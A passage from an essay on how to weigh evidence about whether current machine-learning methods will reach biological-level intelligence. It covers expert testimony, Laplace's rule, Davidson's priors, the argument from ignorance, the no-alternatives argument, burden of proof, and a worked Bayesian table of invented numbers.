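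Agreeing in advance doesn't remove every dispute. Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought she had clearly been wrong, but Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that the result was more ambiguous when she checked. The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet have broad discretion, so some argument after the fact is still possible. Erdil's other forecast for 2027, robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, will be easier to judge.

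### What an expert's opinion adds

Suppose a reader already knows the evidence E and then hears an expert's testimony T. The odds on a claim H become

$$\frac{P(H\mid E,T)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E,T)}=\frac{P(T\mid H,E)}{P(T\mid\text{not }H,E)}\times\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}$$

If the expert's opinion follows from E alone, and the reader has weighed E correctly, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the testimony adds nothing. It adds something if the expert has seen more evidence, as people inside the companies have, or interprets the evidence better than the reader does. Most readers can learn a lot from a specialist's interpretation, because few can judge for themselves whether, for example, METR's methods are sound.

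Experts who rely on the same source should not be counted as independent evidence. Patel and *AI 2027* both rely on METR's estimate. If that estimate has a likelihood ratio of 3 for some claim, someone starting from even odds should move to 75%. Counting METR, Patel and *AI 2027* as three independent sources would give a ratio of 27 (3 × 3 × 3) and a probability of 96%.

The choice of which experts to quote can mislead readers even when every expert is sincere. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported in November that experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Among thousands of researchers, a reporter can nearly always find some who have recently become more confident, and people who haven't changed their minds rarely make the news. Tracking a group chosen beforehand gives a better measure of how opinion is changing. A group of 264 LEAP experts and superforecasters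 forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, and did so again nine months later. The second time, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one level, and 74% stayed within one. The second round was in spring 2026, before most of the results in mathematics, so another round would be informative.

A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that AI company leaders' statements are weak evidence because of their financial incentives. Yet in Todd's comparison, the leaders' forecasts came closest to what happened. Seeing unreleased models may have helped them, or they may always predict fast progress, which looks accurate whenever progress is fast. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a period of slower progress to check whether the leaders had predicted it.

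Nvidia's Jensen Huang would probably have announced AGI whether or not it had arrived, so his announcement was weak evidence. An admission against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. In October, Google reported no significant acceleration of its AI research even though it had reasons to boast, so that report deserves more weight than an equally confident announcement of a breakthrough. A concession from a skeptic such as Marcus or LeCun would be unusually good evidence that current methods work, because Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry and LeCun's company depends on a rival approach.

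## How to weigh the belief where direct evidence is missing

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move a belief, but applying it requires a starting probability. Nobody has built a machine with biological-level intelligence, so there are no past cases to estimate it from. People usually base it instead on how long the search has lasted or how long other hard inventions took. This choice matters most when direct evidence is scarce, because there is little else to correct a poor starting probability.

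### Laplace's rule and the choice of trial

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a fixed but unknown chance of success on each trial, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

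This is the ordinary success rate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added.

Most historians date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If every year since then was a failed attempt to build AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success next year is 1/72, or 1.4%. (Brockman and Huang would say that the failures ended in September, so the calculation is for people who disagree with them.) More generally, after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

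$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

which gives 10/81, or 12%, for the next ten years.

Counting months instead of years hardly changes the probability, since 120/961 is also about 12%. Other definitions of a trial change it a lot. Suppose the computation behind the largest AI systems has doubled 60 times and will double 20 more times in the next decade. If each doubling is a trial, the chance is 20/81, or about 25%. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, there are so many past and future trials that the chance is simply the future share of all the work. If the next decade brings as much AI research as all the years since 1956, that share is 50%. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) gives probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranging from 14% to 71% when only the definition of a trial changes.

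More seriously, Laplace's rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, whatever is being tried. By this rule, treating each year as a trial, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, even though ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but takes the chance of success on the first one from the history of similar projects. If that chance is 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

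$$\frac{1}{N+n}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2. Davidson also chooses a number of imaginary successes, which determines how quickly failures change the estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures lower a chance of 1/100 to 1/200 with one imaginary success, as in the formula above, but only to 1/110 with ten.

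To choose N, Davidson looked at technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, inventions that transformed work, and famous mathematical conjectures. Eleven ambitious scientific and technical goals had taken a median of 75 years. Davidson chose an N between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as the central value, and called the evidence for this range fairly weak. With N at 300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, and the chance for the next ten years is 2.6%.

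Davidson then averaged this with versions that count researchers' work and computation, and allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% under other plausible assumptions. The estimate was made as of the end of 2020 and deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, so it is a starting point before looking at the evidence and would make a poor forecast today.

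A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* dismisses the method as useless because there was no clear-cut first trial whose chance of success could be used to estimate the chances of later ones. The objection has some merit, since nobody at Dartmouth was attempting what companies do now. But any starting probability rests on some comparison, and other people can at least dispute Davidson's.

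In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson describes an odd consequence of the approach for someone who, in 1956, gave a 20% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise followed Laplace's rule. The rule gives only a 1/71 chance of 70 straight years of failure if AGI is possible, so by now this person should be 95% sure that it is impossible. Had they started with a first-year chance of success of 1/100, the figure would be only 30%. Seventy years of failure are strong evidence of impossibility only for someone who expected quick success. People who shared Herbert Simon's confidence in 1965 should have learned a great deal by 1985, while those who expected the work to take a century should have learned very little.

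### When missing evidence counts

Suppose a well-funded project looks for a result that it has an 80% chance of finding if a claim is true and a 30% chance of finding if the claim is false. It finds nothing. For someone who began at even odds, the new odds are

$$\frac{1-0.80}{1-0.30}\times\frac{1}{1}=\frac{0.20}{0.70}\approx 0.29$$

which is a probability of 22%.

If nobody had looked, the probability would have stayed at 50%. Similarly, nobody has yet run many of the experiments suggested in earlier sections, such as measuring how the computation needed for training grows as situations become more complicated, so their missing results are not evidence for either side.

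Silence from a project that might keep a discovery secret is weaker evidence against the claim, but it is still evidence. If the project would publish a discovery only half the time, the chance of hearing about one is 40% if the claim is true and 15% if it is false. Silence then lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 41%. If the project published every discovery, silence would lower it to 22%. This applies when outsiders judge a company that has unreleased models and has announced no breakthrough in learning from small amounts of data.

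The philosopher Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, gives a formula for the case where people have searched for something and not found it. Let a be the probability, before the search, that the thing doesn't exist, and let s be the probability that people would have found it if it did. Then

$$P(\text{it doesn't exist}\mid\text{nobody found it})=\frac{1}{1+(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)}$$

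If a is 0.2 and s is 0.9, the answer is 71%. So even someone who strongly expected a thorough search to succeed can be persuaded by its failure.

The formula applies to the suspicion that some undiscovered barrier will stop machine learning short of biological-level intelligence. Someone who starts out 50% confident that there is no such barrier, and thinks researchers would have had a 60% chance of finding one by now if it existed, should become 71% confident that there isn't one. If the chance of finding it was only 10%, that confidence should rise to 53%.

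Dellsén suggests judging s by how hard the subject is to think about, how willing researchers are to consider alternatives, how many researchers there are, how skilled they are, and how long they have been looking. AI has plenty of skilled researchers, but the transformer dates only from 2017, and companies pay people to improve it rather than to prove its limits. Researchers would be unlikely to miss a barrier that had already halted progress, but they could easily have missed one further ahead.

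Logic textbooks list "nobody has shown it, so it is false" as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the usual examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones, which agrees with the calculations above. One objection comes from geology, where, according to Brewer in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, scientists who study the distant past rely on missing traces even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because it gives them something to build on while they investigate related hypotheses. That is a good reason to adopt an assumption for research, but it doesn't make the assumption more probable.

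### Counting the same evidence twice

Take someone who gives a claim odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, and then learns of two results, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the results are independent, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 3\times 3=3$$

or 75%. If the second result merely repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same test, its ratio is 1 and the odds are

$$\frac{1}{3}\times 3\times 1=1$$

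or 50%.

Most pairs of results are partly dependent, so the ratio for the second result should be its probability given the first if the claim is true, divided by its probability given the first if the claim is false. Suppose a model takes two similar puzzle tests. If current methods can produce general learning, it has an independent 90% chance of passing each. If they can't, there is a 30% chance that its developers trained it on enough puzzles of this type for it to pass both, and otherwise it fails both. The first pass has a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. But if the claim is false, a model that passed the first test is certain to pass the second, so the ratio for the second pass is only 0.9. Starting from 25%, the first pass raises the probability of the claim to 50%, and the second lowers it to 47%.

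If the second test is instead one where practice with puzzles doesn't help, a model without general learning has only a 10% chance of passing. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability from 50% to 90%. After one success, the best next test is the one most likely to expose the shortcut critics suspect.

Several failures can also have the same cause. For example, ten small language models trained on the same children's speech may all fail at forming questions because they had too little computation.

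A starting probability can already reflect the evidence that someone later uses to update it. Davidson admits that knowing AGI had not arrived may have influenced his choice of N. If it did, lowering the estimate to account for the years without AGI counts those years twice and makes his result too low.

### Whether a lack of alternatives is evidence

Some people trust current methods because nothing else has come close. Philosophers of physics have studied this argument in detail, since many physicists trust string theory without experimental confirmation, partly because they know of no promising rival. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove in *The No Alternatives Argument* that a failed search for rivals can make a theory more probable.

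Their proof depends on the number of rival theories that fit the known facts, which is unknown. Scientists are more likely to find no rivals if few exist, and if few exist, the theory they already have is more likely to be right. A failed search for rivals therefore makes it more probable that few exist, and so that the theory is right.

The proof has five assumptions. First, once we know how many rivals there are, the failed search must give no further information about whether the theory is right. Second, the number of rivals must not depend on how hard the problem is. Third, the search must never become more likely to fail as the number of rivals grows, or less likely to fail as the problem gets harder. Fourth, extra rivals must never make the theory more likely to be right. Fifth, the number of rivals must be uncertain, and it must affect both the chance that the search fails and the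 chance that the theory is right.

For example, suppose the theory has either no rivals or three, with equal probability. With no rivals it is certainly right, and with three it has a 1 in 4 chance, so its probability starts at 62.5%. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that if three rivals exist, a search misses them all 10% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. If the search finds no rivals, the theory's probability rises to 75%, but the probability that the problem is hard rises proportionally more, from 50% to 63%. Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search may mainly show that the problem is too hard for the people working on it.

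The result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the chance of there being no rivals is 5% instead of 50%, the failed search raises the theory's probability only from 29% to 32%. Tushar Menon has argued that a failed search significantly supports a theory only if the starting probabilities are implausible. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, Dawid replies that suitable probabilities are plausible in a field with a record of success.

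Even so, Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, doesn't think the argument can establish much without support from the past success of similar theories, or from the theory's success at explaining things it was not designed to explain. In the 1980s, particle physicists used the argument to predict the Higgs mechanism in general, without trusting any particular version, and experimenters found the Higgs particle in 2012. Current machine learning methods have some support of the second kind, since networks trained to predict text turned out to be able to write programs and even predict brain activity. The field's past record is more mixed, as Simon's forecasts show.

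The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes the main case against such arguments. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he points to the succession from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, Newton's and today's. At each stage, the available evidence also supported a later theory that nobody had yet thought of. If this is typical, failing to think of a rival theory is poor evidence that none exists.

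Philip Kitcher answers that critics should produce a serious rival before asking anyone to give up a theory. Ruhmkorff (2011) argues in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that Stanford's history provides no evidence that the theories accepted today have such rivals. Dellsén adds that a larger community searching for longer is less likely to have missed a serious rival, so the failures of small scientific communities centuries ago are little evidence about large modern ones.

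Dellsén's reply is less reassuring in AI than in chemistry, because the leading AI methods are young and much of the research effort goes into variations on them. The history of AI also differs a little from Stanford's examples, in which scientists had not yet thought of the theory that later succeeded. Researchers knew about neural networks in the 1950s, but mostly neglected them for long periods before they became the leading approach.

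A bigger difficulty is that several methods can all work, whereas rival theories cannot all be true. If somebody invented a better way to train machines, current methods might still reach biological-level intelligence too. Nor does the failure of every other known method show that this one will succeed, because the right method may not be among the known ones. The existence of brains shows that some process can produce this level of intelligence, but not that engineers already have a method that can.

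The argument fits the in-principle claim better than the claim about current methods. One theory holds that brains work through processes a computer could simulate, and its best-known rival is Penrose's proposal of an uncomputable process. Neuroscientists have studied neurons for over a century without finding one, which makes the first theory more probable. A more modest claim is appropriate for current methods. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) observes that cautious scientists seldom say a theory has no alternatives, and instead call it the best available. If rival methods were properly funded, their failure would be informative and would strengthen that claim.

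### Who bears the burden of proof

Arguments about AI often become disputes over who has to prove what. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) cites Richard Gaskins's summary of a style of public debate: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Believers and skeptics can both argue this way indefinitely.

Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) point out in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation* that a critical discussion often aims only to raise or lower confidence in a claim. There, it is fairer to ask people for evidence in proportion to how much their confidence has changed. Someone who has gone from 5% to 60% on AGI within ten years has multiplied their odds by 28.5, from 1:19 to 3:2. They should be able to name observations whose likelihood ratios multiply to about that much.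 Someone who has gone from 50% to 1% needs a factor of 99 in the other direction.

Predicting that a trend will continue needs little justification over a short period, but more as the forecast gets longer. METR's time horizon doubled about nine times, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 hours in September 2026. If each doubling counts as a successful trial, Laplace's rule gives a 10/11 chance (91%) of another doubling. It gives a 10/19 chance (53%) of nine more, which would take the horizon from a week's work to about ten years' work. The choice of trial is as debatable here as it was for AGI, but the calculation shows why a prediction for 2030 needs more justification than one for next spring.

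People who expect the trend to break can also appeal to the 53%, because they need no special reason to doubt that a trend will last forever, though they do need one to predict that it will break soon. By 1995 the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling for decades, and anyone who predicted that this would soon end had to explain why. But an engineer could say roughly where the doubling had to stop, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. A forecast that AI will slow down once reinforcement learning uses a large share of all computation also includes a cause, so it is worth considering even if it turns out to be wrong.

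People who say that machine intelligence is impossible have the heaviest burden of proof, because their claim covers every machine that anyone could build. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, examine the similar claim that only living things can be conscious. Some versions accept that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does. They argue that no experiment could support those versions, because the machine would behave just like the conscious brain. Other versions hold that biology makes possible some kind of processing that machines can't match. These can be tested only if their supporters say what the processing is and show that consciousness depends on it.

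The paper is about consciousness, but its reasoning is an even stronger challenge to skepticism about machine intelligence. Biological-level intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, so anyone who accepts that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does has accepted that a machine could in principle reach it. A skeptic therefore has to name something that brains do and machines can't. One candidate is that neurons vary continuously, while digital computers round their numbers, and in a chaotic system tiny rounding errors grow until the simulation no longer follows the original. Klatzmann and Doerig reply that the weather is chaotic too, yet computers can reproduce how hurricanes form and move. A skeptic would have to show that intelligence depends on the brain's exact sequence of states and not just on its general patterns.

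Certainty that current methods will succeed also needs a strong argument, because it requires ruling out any obstacle that nobody has noticed yet.

### Belief and action

In "The Ethics of Belief" (1877), the mathematician William Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself into believing that an old ship is safe, then collects the insurance when it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe it was safe on the evidence he had. He concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

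William James argued in "The Will to Believe" (1896) that people want to gain truths as well as avoid errors, and that someone who always waits for proof will miss some truths. If a choice is important and unavoidable, and evidence can't settle it, James thought people were entitled to decide based on their hopes. He gave the example of friendship. If I trust that you like me, I behave in a way that makes you more likely to like me, but if I wait for proof, I may never get it.

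The forecast that current methods will reach biological-level intelligence is a little like friendship in that believing in it might help bring it about, because investors who believe the forecast pay for the chips needed. But their confidence doesn't affect whether current methods are capable of it. James's argument is also about whether to believe a claim, whereas people can give a claim about AI a probability, such as 30%. This makes Clifford's rule easier to follow, because evidence too weak to justify 95% confidence may be enough to justify 30%.

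Action is different, because a government either passes a law or doesn't. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence scientists should require before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should want more evidence that a drug contains no deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk". Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Heather Douglas answered in 2000 that scientists can't entirely avoid judging how bad mistakes would be, because they make such judgments while producing the data. In her example, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed cancer in studies of the pollutant dioxin.

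People who test AI have to make the same sort of judgment when they decide whether to count a right answer that an agent reached in a suspicious way. A strict rule makes them less likely to credit a machine with an ability it lacks, but more likely to miss one it has. Developers who fear missing a dangerous ability may reasonably want a looser rule than skeptics who fear being fooled, so it helps when testers publish results under both.

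Once there is a probability p, the simplest rule for a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is to take it if

$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss if machines reach human level by some date. It is worth buying if the probability of that is above 2%, so someone who puts it at 5% should buy it. The same person should refuse an investment that triples in value if machines reach human level by then and becomes worthless if they don't, because it makes money on average only if the probability is above 33%. Supporting precautions therefore doesn't mean that a person thinks machines are likely to reach human level.

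Researchers can have good reasons to work on an approach other than the one they think most likely to succeed. Dawid notes that a young physicist might sensibly choose an undeveloped theory because it offers a better chance of a leading role. Similarly, a laboratory could back an approach it gives a 5% chance of success, if few others are trying it and success would be valuable enough.

### A worked assessment

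All the numbers in this assessment are invented to illustrate the method, and readers can replace them with their own. Each of the four claims implies the one before it, so the possibilities divide most easily into five cases that don't overlap. The forecast's deadline is the end of 2040.

The starting column is meant to show what a reasonable person would believe before seeing the findings in the other columns. The in-principle claim starts at 90%, mainly because brains exist, so their existence must not be counted again later. The forecast starts at 15%, toward the top of Davidson's range for AGI by 2036. The numbers in the middle columns show how probable each finding is in each case relative to the other cases. For example, the success with new games and open mathematical problems gets a 6 if current methods can reach biological-level intelligence and a 2 if only some other kind of trained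 network can, so it is three times as probable in the first case.

| Case | Start | Fly-brain simulations | New games and proofs | Gap in learning from little data | Fast growth in task length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No computer could do it | 10% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| A computer could, but no trained network | 10% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4% |
| A trained network could, but not current methods | 45% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 35% |
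| Current methods could, but won't by 2040 | 20% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| Current methods will by 2040 | 15% | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 35% |

Each figure in the last column comes from multiplying the numbers across its row and dividing by the total for all the rows. The third row, for instance, is 45 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 360, out of a total of 1,020. Adding up the cases in which each claim is true gives 98% for the in-principle claim, 94% for the network claim, 59% for the current-methods claim and 35% for the forecast.

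The games and the proofs share a column because similar models produced both, and critics suspect that both results come from heavy training on problems a computer can check. The gap in learning counts against current methods by a factor of only 2, because the claim allows for refinement of those methods and few well-funded teams have tried to close the gap.

The next table changes one input at a time.

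| Change | In principle | Network | Current methods | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 94% | 59% | 35% |
| Leave out the fly-brain simulations | 96% | 92% | 58% | 35% |
| Leave out the growth in task length | 98% | 93% | 50% | 21% |
| Judge performance only, and ignore the gap in learning | 99% | 96% | 74% | 44% |
| Count the games and the proofs as two independent findings | 99% | 99% | 82% | 49% |
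| Attribute more of the success to tuning (4 instead of 1, 1 and 2 in the first three cases) | 95% | 85% | 38% | 23% |
| Start current methods at 10% and the forecast at 4% | 97% | 92% | 21% | 12% |

The probability of the in-principle claim stays at 95% or above in every case, and the fly simulations barely change the estimate of someone who began at 90%. The probability of the current-methods claim ranges from 21% to 82%. It depends most on the starting probability and on whether one counts the games and proofs as two successes, as one, or as partly the product of tuning. Someone who starts at 10% and also attributes more of the success to tuning ends at 11%.

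One experiment could bring these people's estimates much closer together. Suppose a network built with current methods learned language from 100 million words as well as a thirteen-year-old does, and suppose this was ten times as likely if the current-methods claim is true as if it is false. The result would replace the column for the gap in learning. Someone with the original starting numbers would then be 97% confident in the claim, and someone who had started at 10% would be 84% confident.
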